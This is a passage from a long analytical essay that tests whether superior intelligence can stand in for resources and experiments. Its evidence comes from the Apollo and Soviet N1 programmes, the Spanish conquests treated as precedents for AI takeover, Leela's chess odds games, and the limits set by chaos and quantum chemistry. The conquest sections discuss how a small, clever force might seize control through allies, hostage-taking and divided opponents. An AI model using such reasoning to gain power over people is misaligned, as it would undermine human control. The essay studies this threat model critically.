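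Engineers could solve some problems only by testing. The F-1 engines in the Saturn V's first stage sometimes destroyed themselves because the burning gases developed violent oscillations that no theory of the time could predict. Engineers tried one design after another for the plate that sprays propellant into the engine. To test each design, they set off small bombs inside a running engine and measured how quickly the oscillations died away. They needed about 2,000 full-scale firings to find a reliable design. A much better theory might have made many of these firings unnecessary, but engineers would also have needed computers powerful enough to apply it.

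A bolder plan did reduce the number of test launches. Von Braun's engineers wanted to fly the Saturn V's first stage with dummy stages on top and add the real ones over several launches. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight programme, decided to fly all the real stages together from the start. The first launch succeeded in November 1967, and the third carried astronauts to the Moon. Von Braun later said that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision. The risk was reasonable partly because NASA had already fired each stage on the ground.

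NASA was much less careful about a test that seemed safe. On 27 January 1967 the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in the Apollo 1 spacecraft when a fire killed them. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure and a lot of flammable material. The hatch opened inwards, and the crew couldn't pull it open against the pressure. Because the rocket held no fuel, NASA hadn't classed the rehearsal as hazardous. Investigators never identified the exact cause of the fire, but they found vulnerable wiring and poor workmanship. NASA then redesigned the hatch, removed most of the flammable material and stopped using pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad. No Apollo crew flew until October 1968.

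Engineers already knew that things burn fiercely in pure oxygen, and a few months earlier an executive at General Electric had written to the manager of the spacecraft programme about the danger of fire. So the accident came from a failure to put known facts together and act on them. A mind that could keep the whole spacecraft in view might have seen the danger without new experiments. The fire is therefore good evidence for the marginal claim, though someone would still have needed the authority to stop the rehearsal and delay the programme.

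### The Soviet N1

The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into orbit, so it had able designers. Its engineers also planned to use lunar orbit rendezvous. Their Moon rocket, the N1, weighed about 2,800 tonnes, almost as much as the Saturn V, but it burned kerosene in every stage, while the Saturn V burned hydrogen in its upper two. The N1 could put about 95 tonnes into low orbit, compared with at least 120 for the Saturn V, and the Soviets planned to land one cosmonaut, compared with Apollo's two astronauts.

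Quarrels between the designers made the work harder. Sergei Korolev, who led the N1, fell out with the country's leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuel to use, and Glushko refused to make the engines. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose firm made aircraft engines, and the N1's first stage had 30 fairly small engines, compared with five on the Saturn V's. Meanwhile another designer, Vladimir Chelomei, won approval for a separate project to fly people around the Moon. The government approved a landing only in August 1964, three years after Kennedy's speech, and Korolev died in January 1966.

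The Soviet engineers also never built a stand for firing the complete first stage. Kuznetsov's early engines could run only once, so workers tested a sample from each batch and installed the others without firing them. The 30 engines first ran together at the launch in February 1969. That flight and the next three all failed before the first stage had finished firing. The second rocket fell back and wrecked its launch pad 17 days before the Apollo 11 landing. The government stopped the programme in 1974.

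Both countries had good designers and the same plan for landing, but the Soviet programme had weaker coordination, less testing and much less money. Estimates put Soviet spending on the landing programme at about 3 billion roubles by the early 1970s. Soviet prices make any conversion rough, but this is clearly far less than Apollo's $25.8 billion. The effects of testing and money are hard to separate, because the Soviets left out the test stand partly to save money and time. Divided leadership is easier to separate from the budget. Paying rival designers for overlapping projects would have been wasteful at any level of spending, and it did more harm because the Soviet Union had less to spend.

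Later events suggest that the engines were promising. Kuznetsov developed an improved version that workers could test and then fly. It might have saved the N1, but the programme ended before an N1 flew with it. An American company bought dozens of the improved engines in the 1990s, and they powered the Antares rocket from 2013. After one apparently failed and destroyed an Antares in 2014, the rocket's makers switched to a different engine.

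### What later missions inherited

If knowledge steadily replaces labour, going to the Moon should be far cheaper today than in the 1960s, and for robotic missions it is. In March 2025 the Texas company Firefly Aerospace landed a robot called Blue Ghost 1 on the Moon. In June 2026 NASA announced that three companies would receive $600 million for four more robotic landings, or $150 million per landing, according to Kovac (2026), in *NASA unveils four new missions to help make its ambitious moon base*. The 21 robotic missions of the Apollo era cost about $12 billion in today's money, or $570 million each, though many of them were orbiters or probes meant to crash, and companies today sometimes add their own money.

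These robotic missions are also much easier than Apollo because the robots don't return to Earth. By the same rough figures, landing a tonne from lunar orbit takes 0.9 tonnes of propellant, while landing it and bringing it back to Earth takes 3.7.

Today's companies have inherited equipment as well as knowledge, and would struggle to reach the Moon with knowledge alone. Firefly bought a ride on a Falcon 9, a rocket that SpaceX had already flown hundreds of times. NASA (2026) reports that Griffin-1, a lander from Voyager Technologies, spent nearly three months in tests at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. TRT Haber's *NASA Ay Üssü projesinde tarihi eşik* reports that Blue Origin tested its lander in Chamber A at NASA's Johnson Space Center, a giant vacuum chamber that dates from Apollo. NASA also plans to build a lunar rover from spare parts and test models of its Mars rovers,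 and expects this to save time and money.

Inherited knowledge has not made landing reliable either. Foust (2026), in *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*, counts four flights so far under NASA's commercial delivery programme, of which only Blue Ghost 1 fully succeeded. Astrobotic's Peregrine had a propulsion fault soon after launch and never attempted a landing. Two landers from Intuitive Machines fell over. Workers had failed to switch off a safety lock on the first one before launch, so the lasers meant to measure its height couldn't fire. In the 1960s, five of the seven Surveyors landed successfully. The numbers are small, and NASA deliberately accepted a higher risk of failure in return for low prices, but these results suggest that each new organization has to learn some of the skill for itself.

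Building the machines remains slow too. NASA hoped for as many as four commercial landings in 2026, but no lander had launched by late October. Firefly's second lander was still waiting for its engines. Blue Origin's rocket had exploded on its launch pad in May, and TecnoAndroid's *New Glenn, ritorno al volo non prima del 22 gennaio 2027* reports that the rocket will not fly again before late January 2027. NASA had talked of nine landings in 2027, but Nicky Fox, who runs its science programmes, has since played this down, saying that for ten landings "you have to have ten landers ready to go."

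Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, is a closer comparison with Apollo. Its astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, and NASA plans a landing in 2028. Dreier projects that Artemis will have cost about $105 billion by then, a little over a third of what Apollo cost up to its first landing. The real saving is smaller, because his count leaves out the years of spending on the rocket and capsule before 2017 and the part of the landers that SpaceX and Blue Origin are paying for themselves. Artemis will also have taken about 11 years from 2017 to its first landing, compared with eight for Apollo.

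NASA still uses some of Apollo's ideas. Under one of the two current plans for the 2028 landing (NASA, 2026), the lander will meet the crew's capsule in lunar orbit, much as Houbolt wanted. But NASA is having to rebuild engineering skills that it had come to buy from contractors. In one recent case, its own staff redesigned, built and tested a fuel-line part in five months, for about a tenth of the cost an outside supplier had estimated.

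Jared Isaacman, who runs NASA, says he can move faster now because of competition with China. "The latitude to execute on our strategy is based on China," he said in September 2026, adding that very little of the past year's progress would have happened without this competition. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for Apollo six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into orbit.

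## Winning against greater resources in the Spanish conquests and in chess

Anyone trying to take over a country faces people who fight back, usually with far more soldiers and supplies, whereas the Americans and Soviets racing to the Moon didn't try to shoot down each other's rockets. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the most famous cases of a few people beating many. Chess is a much smaller contest, but we can measure how far skill makes up for missing resources by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces.

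### A few hundred Spaniards against two empires

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors and 16 horses. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and perhaps 200,000 people lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés soon found allies among peoples who resented paying tribute to the Aztecs. His most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, who fought Cortés for about two weeks before joining him. In November he entered Tenochtitlan as a guest of its ruler, Moctezuma, and then took him prisoner.

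In June 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, killing several hundred of them and many more of their Tlaxcalan allies. Cortés recovered partly through luck. That spring the governor of Cuba had sent about 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him, and Cortés had defeated Narváez and recruited most of the force. Smallpox had also arrived, probably on Narváez's ships, and that autumn it spread through Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor. When Cortés besieged the city in May 1521, he had about 900 Spaniards and at least 50,000 Indigenous soldiers, or as many as 200,000 by some estimates. The city fell in August.

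Francisco Pizarro had 168 men, 62 of them on horseback, when he reached the Inca town of Cajamarca in November 1532. The Inca ruler Atahualpa was nearby with an army of perhaps 40,000. A few years earlier, the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir had died, probably in an epidemic that had spread ahead of the Spaniards. Atahualpa had then fought his half-brother Huáscar for the throne and had just won. He came to meet Pizarro with several thousand attendants, most of them without serious weapons. The Spaniards rushed out of the buildings around the square, killed perhaps 2,000 or more people, and captured Atahualpa without losing a man. His army held back while he was a hostage. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom, executed him in July 1533, and entered the capital, Cuzco, with help from Huáscar's supporters.

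Many of these figures come from the conquerors themselves. In the student paper *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner warns that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war. They also had good reason to exaggerate the number of their enemies and say little about their allies.

### Kokotajlo's precedents

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, draws a lesson about AI from these events in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand soldiers, though he got more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro did.

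Kokotajlo was replying to people who thought an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The conquerors started with a tiny share of the power in their regions, and he considers their advantages modest. Steel armour didn't make the Spaniards invulnerable, and they had little gunpowder. The Portuguese fought enemies with similar weapons.

Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He also finds it unlikely that one corner of Europe happened to produce three brilliant commanders at the same time. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered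 the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

If this is right, the conquests are evidence for the value of experience, and the argument needs another step before it applies to AI. Kokotajlo supplies one by suggesting that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. That could be true, but the conquests don't test it. Franklin's sailors starved in the Arctic among well-fed Inuit, which gives some reason to doubt it. An AI system could read about Cortés, but this might not give it an advantage, since the people it was trying to outwit could read about him too.

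### Allies, disease and failed expeditions

Historians now mostly reject the idea that a handful of Europeans defeated an empire. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes the outcome mainly to disease, divisions among Indigenous peoples and steel weapons. He also argues that Cortés's most celebrated moves, such as seizing the ruler, were routine Spanish practice in the Caribbean. This supports Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience, but it suggests that individual genius mattered little.

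In Mexico, Indigenous allies did most of the fighting. Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 2% of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan. Allies also fed them, and thousands of Tlaxcalan porters carried the timber for 13 small warships over the mountains to the lake around the city. Counting only the Spaniards therefore greatly exaggerates the disadvantage, since the besiegers together may well have outnumbered the defenders. This objection is weaker for Peru, because no Indigenous army fought beside Pizarro at Cajamarca, though allies became important later.

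Kokotajlo has two replies to the objection about disease. Disease can't explain Albuquerque's success, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. And even if disease had reduced American strength by 90%, the conquerors would still have faced enormous odds. The 90% figure is too high for these years, since most of the fall in population came after the conquests. But disease did more harm than the number of deaths shows. Smallpox killed rulers, while most of the Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. It killed Tlaxcalan leaders too, and Cortés helped to choose some of their successors. In Peru an epidemic probably started the war over the throne.

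Kokotajlo once conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew this after reading three histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says again that his reading did not change his overall opinion. The concession was reasonable for Peru, at least, because Pizarro could hardly have taken and held Cuzco so easily if half the empire had not just lost a war to Atahualpa.

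The last objection is that many expeditions failed. Kokotajlo denies that he picked a few successes from many attempts, and he is right that Mexico and Peru were the two largest empires in the Americas. But Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto took more than 600 into the same region in 1539. About half died, and they founded no colony. The Spaniards needed about twenty years and several attempts to conquer most of Yucatán, and the last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697. Albuquerque failed to take Aden, and he captured ports that his heavily armed ships could reach rather than the large states inland.

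The expeditions that failed often went to places with no central government. These places had no emperor to kidnap and no tax system to take over, and defeating one town did little to subdue the next. A large empire with resentful subjects may have been easier for a small force to conquer than many independent villages.

### Is winning allies a skill?

Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo could answer that recruiting allies is itself a strategic skill, and Cortés clearly had some of it. On the coast he persuaded the Totonacs, subjects of the Aztecs, to arrest Moctezuma's tax collectors. He then secretly freed two of the collectors and sent them to Moctezuma with friendly messages. The Totonacs now needed his protection, and Moctezuma had reason to think him a friend. Cortés relied on interpreters for all this, especially Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Maya and Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language.

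But Cortés's skill at exploiting divisions among his opponents depended on a hatred between Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan that he had not created. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons for the alliance, and probably saw themselves as recruiting useful foreigners to help finish an old war. Some of their leaders wanted to keep fighting the Spaniards instead. If those leaders had prevailed, Cortés would probably have died in Tlaxcala despite his skill.

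The allies also misjudged where the alliance would lead. They expected to share in the victory, and Tlaxcala did receive some privileges, but they became subjects of Spain. Few people in Tlaxcala could have foreseen in 1519 that thousands more Spaniards would arrive after the conquest.

None of this shows that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. They had steel, horses and ocean-going ships because people across Europe, Asia and North Africa had accumulated the necessary knowledge over thousands of years, and few of Cortés's men could have forged a sword. Their immunity to smallpox had nothing to do with thinking. The Spaniards' opponents also learned fast. The Aztecs drove stakes into the lake bed to stop the Spanish ships. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, besieged them in Cuzco, and his forces destroyed several columns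 of reinforcements. The next year he flooded a plain to stop the Spanish cavalry. These methods came too late to save the Inca empire, but an independent state survived in the mountains until 1572.

The conquests show that a small group can take over a society without first having more power than everyone else in it. It can do so with weapons its opponents have never faced, experience they lack, and help from those opponents' enemies. The Spaniards had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from these cases how far skill alone would have taken them, but chess lets us look at skill separately.

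### Chess with missing pieces

Each side in chess starts with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. To make a game more even, the stronger player can give odds, which means starting without one of these pieces. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), by the developers of the free chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela), gives approximate values of 3 points for a knight, 4.6 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If a pawn is worth 1, a full set comes to about 39 points, of which a knight is 8%, a rook 12% and a queen 23%. Between good players of equal strength, starting without a knight is normally enough to lose the game.

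Ratings measure the players' skill. With one point for a win and half a point for a draw, a player whose rating is *D* points higher than the opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game. A lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. On the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, a strong club player has a rating of about 2000, an international master about 2400, a grandmaster 2500 or more, and the best players in the world about 2800.

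Time matters as well. In a game at 3'+2", each player starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with every move. Blitz games are played at about this speed, while a classical game can last for hours.

### Programs that expect mistakes

An ordinary chess program looks ahead through many possible positions and assumes that the opponent will find the best replies. If it starts without a queen, it rates every move as losing. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps to tune Leela for odds games, explains in a 2025 forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, that the deeper the program searches, the more firmly it rates its position as hopeless, and it picks whichever move would delay defeat longest against another engine. Against a human, it would do better to set a difficult problem, even if a perfect reply exists.

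*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on the chess site Lichess, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player also gains nothing when the opponent chooses rock too often.

Leela's developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the program assume a weaker opponent. They then trained a new neural network on games at knight odds. The opponent in those games was an engine that imitated strong human players (Marcogio9, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, 2024).

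The third change was to the search. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, introduced a method in which the program examines the opponent's replies to a move a limited number of times, then stops updating how likely each reply is. It goes on improving its own play, but the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes however long the search runs. Joshi tested this at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

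| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Increasing the search from 800 positions to 20,000 made the program worse when it used ordinary search, but much better when it used Joshi's method. The results differed because the two methods used different assumptions about the opponent.

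The odds versions also avoid even exchanges of pieces, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). Human players with extra material should want exchanges for the same reason.

### Results against strong players

The first two matches in the table below come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). The next two come from Kaufman's forum posts, including one in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). The last two come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

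| Leela plays without | Opponent (approximate FIDE rating) | Year | Time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara (2690) | 2024 | Fast games, some at 3'+2" | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang (2690) | 2024 | Fast games, some at 3'+2" | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura (2800) | 2025 | 3'+2" | 14–2 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura (2800) | 2025 | 3'+2" | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players (average 2166) | 2025 | 90'+30" | 22–9 |
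| Queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong (over 2700 at blitz) | 2026 | 3'+1" | 14–20 |

The first two matches almost directly test the marginal claim that extra intelligence alone brings much more power. The handicap was the same and the opponents had almost equal ratings, but between the matches the developers replaced contempt with the specially trained network, and Leela's score rose from 30% to 68%. The matches were short, but later results suggest the same thing. Before Nakamura played, members of the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 blitz games against the version he faced.

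Xiong won a public challenge that offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive games. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move, and only Xiong did so. He lost more games than he won on his first day.

One chess programmer objected that blitz proves little, because people make silly mistakes when they have to move so fast. Kaufman (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, replied that slow games are more interesting, but that titled players are hard to recruit for them and cheating is easier. He expects Leela to perform several hundred rating points worse in slow games.

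The Jerusalem event is the best evidence on this. The players there had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela scored 71% without a rook, which by the formula puts it 155 points above its average opponent, at a rating of 2321. The rook-odds version had performed at 2909 in blitz against leading grandmasters, so the humans' extra time lowered its performance rating by nearly 600 points. Players still needed very accurate moves to win. Nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, a measure that compares a player's moves with those of a strong engine.

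### Better opponents need less help

From these results, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates the rating a human needs to score 50% against Leela in classical games. The rating is about 2000 when Leela plays without two knights, though this estimate rests on very few games. It is about 2400 when Leela plays without a rook and about 2600 without one knight. So as the opponent's rating rises from 2000 to 2600, the handicap that makes the games even falls from 6 points of material to 3. If the rating formula holds for odds games, Leela without a rook would score about 91% against a player rated 2000 and about 9% against one rated 2800.

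The same thing happens in blitz, where Leela can give away more. To score evenly against Leela, a human needs a rating of about 2350 when it plays without a queen, about 2580 when it gives a queen for a knight, and about 2900 when it plays without a rook. According to the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, even the smaller advantage of moving first lowers the rating a human needs to break even at queen odds by 160 points on Lichess's own scale.

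The handicap that Leela can overcome should keep shrinking as opponents improve beyond human level. Leela recovers from a handicap only when its opponent makes mistakes, so a perfect player with an extra knight would almost certainly beat any opponent every time. Superior skill therefore helps most in situations too complicated for the opponent to handle.

Greater skill helps less when there is little left to calculate. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess describes losing several times to Leela when it played without a queen. They then beat it within about ten games when it started without its bishops and knights, a third of its material. They did this by exchanging pieces until Leela had so few possible moves that a beginner could check each one.

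These handicaps are tiny compared with the odds people usually quote for the conquests. Leela without a queen still has more than three quarters of its material, but that is too little against a good master with a few minutes to think. Pizarro's men faced an army more than 200 times as large as theirs. Material in chess isn't equivalent to soldiers in a war, but the contrast suggests that the conquerors won because they had better weapons, took a ruler hostage and gained other people's armies, rather than because they got much more out of the same kind of resources.

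### What chess leaves out

Leela could not have done any of those things. Horses were something like a new kind of piece for the Aztecs, but a chess player can't introduce one halfway through a game. Chess pieces never change sides, so an AI system can't win over its opponent's pieces, however good it might be at persuasion. Both players can also see the whole board, whereas Atahualpa could not see the men waiting in the buildings at Cajamarca.

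In these respects, chess probably understates what a clever player with few resources could achieve in the world. But opponents can also conceal their defences, invent weapons and form alliances against a newcomer, as the Tlaxcalans might have done. Hidden information makes planning harder, even for the more intelligent side.

Another difference is that chess allows repeated practice, which makes it a favorable test for a machine. By December 2025 Leela's odds versions had played more than a million games on Lichess, and the developers could study the defeats and try again with a better network. Cortés had decades of Spanish experience to draw on, but if he had lost to the Tlaxcalans he would not have had a second attempt.

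Finally, Leela's opponents agree to play until the game is over. In a real conflict, people can refuse to take part, cut off supplies or switch off a computer. In early 2025, the knight-odds version lost three games on time because its computer crashed or restarted under heavy demand, and better moves could not have prevented those losses.

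## Prediction and design without experiments

Leela can practise endlessly because a computer can simulate chess exactly. Engineers can rarely simulate the world that accurately, and much of the effort behind the bomb, the vaccines and the Moon landings went into finding out how neutrons, patients and rocket engines would behave. If a superintelligence could work this out from what people already know, it could skip many experiments and the delays they cause.

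### What a falling apple reveals

Yudkowsky makes one of the boldest claims about prediction and design without experiments in *That Alien Message* (2008), which is partly a short story. In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140. One day stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second, in a pattern that people read as ones and zeros. After seven weeks they have about 4.2 million bits, which form a grid. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and others follow. Physicists infer that the grids show objects moving in five-dimensional space, and after some corrections they can predict the next grids. The senders turn out to be rather unintelligent beings who are running humanity's universe on a computer. In three of their days, humanity has half a billion years to think. It reads their research, gets onto their internet and pays one of them to mix some vials of proteins, which assemble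 themselves into tiny machines.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple and seriously consider it, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty bits could in principle pick out one possibility from a million, and a single uncompressed webcam frame contains several million bits.

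A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that most of those bits are redundant. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on is no more informative than one from a toy camera. From the first few frames of the apple, an observer could infer that there are solid objects, three dimensions and a steady acceleration, but the 21st frame would add very little to the first 20.

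A more serious problem is underdetermination, which means that several theories fit the same observations equally well. The apple speeds up steadily as it falls. Perhaps the ground pulls everything towards it with a constant force, or the camera is on a spaceship with its engines running, or objects naturally accelerate. In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, and the force weakens with the square of the distance. This also explains the apple's motion, but only if there is an enormous planet just out of view.

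To distinguish Newton's theory from a constant pull, the observer would have to notice gravity getting stronger as the apple approached the Earth. Over a fall of two metres, the increase moves the apple an extra 0.2 micrometres, thousands of times too little for a webcam to detect. Filming two apples wouldn't help either. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart moves each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes them billions of times harder. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in 1798, he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

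General relativity is even harder to distinguish from Newton's theory. The early evidence for it was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and a slight bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers photographed during an eclipse in 1919. To show how little a viewer can infer from a picture, titotal included images of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

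Some of this criticism targets a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made. He said that a superintelligence would consider general relativity, whereas titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe it. One commenter on titotal's essay suggested that general relativity might seem about as simple as Newton's theory to a mind with better mathematics, which would then have no reason to dismiss it. Einstein's work gives this some support. He started from the familiar fact that everything falls at the same rate, and reasoned that standing on the Earth is much like standing in an accelerating spaceship. But he also knew Newton's theory and decades of research on light and electricity. Considering a theory also has little practical use until some observation favours it over its rivals.

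Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) offer a similar thought experiment in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They imagine training a modern AI model on as much text as usual, but with no scientific knowledge from Newton onward. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity. Their guess is plausible, but it concerns today's training methods rather than superintelligence, and nobody has run the experiment on that scale.

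A real AI system could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than one with three frames of video. The more useful question for such a system is how much it could predict from known laws.

### Forecasting a game of pinball

Chaos, one of the limits on Amodei's list, keeps forecasts short even when people know the physical laws exactly. Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, works this out for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, rebounding like light from a mirror. Each bumper has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between bumpers is 5 cm.

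Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small distance *d*. Because the bumper is curved, two paths that far apart hit it at points where the directions its surface faces differ by at least *d/R*. Reflection doubles this difference, so the paths separate at an angle of at least 2*d/R*. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2*Ld/R* apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2*L/R*, which is 5.

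An error in the ball's position the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so we no longer know whether the ball will hit the next one. Measuring the position more precisely doesn't help, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than about 12 bounces.

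The same reasoning gives a general formula for how far ahead anyone can forecast:

horizon = (1 / growth rate) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which errors multiply in each step. If errors grow tenfold per bounce, the growth rate is ln 10, and measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by ln(1,000,000) / ln 10, or six bounces. On Heninger's table, someone who measures the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and accepts an error of 2 cm can predict about three bounces. The best possible measurement would allow about 12. A superintelligence with perfect instruments could therefore predict nearly four times as many bounces, which might be a big advantage in a contest, but it could never predict more.

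AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses games to show how far intelligence can improve on human performance. Most people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so greater intelligence adds nothing. Chess programs play far better than any human. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, which AI Impacts puts at about ten days. Beyond that, averages of past weather predict better than a detailed simulation.

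Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. Their evidence, as described by AI Impacts, includes Swedish data showing that doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. These data are weak support, because voters and company boards also choose people for charisma and other qualities. AI Impacts thinks the argument suggests that a superintelligence would have a smaller advantage than we might expect, but not one close to zero.

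### Controlling what nobody can predict

Heninger notes that expert pinball players mostly keep the ball away from the bumpers. They catch it with the flippers and aim for ramps that score points and bring it back. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can’t predict a game of pinball* objected that a table with no player can't show how well someone could play. In the comments on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a related post, another reader argued that intelligence is about steering events towards a goal, and that prediction is only part of this.

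Controlling a pinball with repeated nudges takes far less precision than predicting its path many bounces ahead. A player who could nudge the ball before every bounce could keep the error at the next bumper below 2 cm indefinitely by placing the ball to within about 4 mm each time. Predicting 12 bounces in advance takes a precision of about one atom. Similarly, *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another. It can swing chaotically, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright.

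The same essay argues that if chaos ruled out a takeover by a superintelligence, it would also rule out successful human planning. But humans make plans that work, even in a world full of chaotic systems. Showing that chaos would stop a superintelligence would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the predictable patterns in the world. This is a good reply to the claim that chaos is a general barrier to intelligence.

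But controlling a system takes more than intelligence. The pinball player has to be at the table, see where the ball is and be able to move it. AI Impacts says that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but they would have to adjust their actions every day as new errors grew. Such continual control requires equipment in the right places and often other people's permission. An AI system couldn't instead rely on one well-chosen action to set off a precise chain of events months later.

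### Why exact chemistry is so hard

The behaviour of molecules is hard to calculate for a different reason. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation that describes the electrons in atoms and molecules. In principle, chemists could use it to predict the properties of nearly any drug or material without making it.

An exact calculation is difficult because electrons repel each other, so the behaviour of each one depends on all the others. The calculation has to keep track of every possible arrangement. Suppose we divide space into a grid with 10 points in each of three directions. One electron can be in 1,000 places, two can be in 1,000 × 1,000 arrangements, and *N* electrons can be in 1,000^*N*. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. That gives 10^84 arrangements, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

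Chemists know more efficient ways to describe electrons, but the work in a general exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of electrons. As in pinball, a huge improvement brings a small gain. On the simple grid, a computer a million times more powerful could handle only two more electrons.

Scientists therefore use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory, which uses the density of electrons at each point instead of tracking every arrangement of them. The amount of computation then grows only as roughly the cube of the number of electrons, but scientists have to approximate how the electrons affect each other. The simplest way, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons around each point as part of a uniform cloud.

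LDA is often badly wrong about the band gap, which is the energy an electron needs to start carrying current through a material. The band gap determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb, and LDA often underestimates it by a factor of two or more. A method called GW is more accurate, but its work grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If LDA takes a minute for 100 electrons and GW takes 100 minutes, larger calculations would take roughly this long on the same computer:

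| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even GW isn't exact. An improved version that Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested in 2006 was still off by roughly a tenth for materials such as zinc oxide. Calculation also can't reveal which impurities a real piece of silicon contains, and a small amount of some impurities can change how it behaves.

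A superintelligence might find much better approximations. Replacing the exact quantum calculation with density functional theory has already helped far more than any faster computer could, which is some evidence for the value of ideas. But nobody knows how accurate a fast approximation can be, so it seems too early to be confident that a superintelligence could calculate whatever it needed.

### How AlphaFold avoided the calculation

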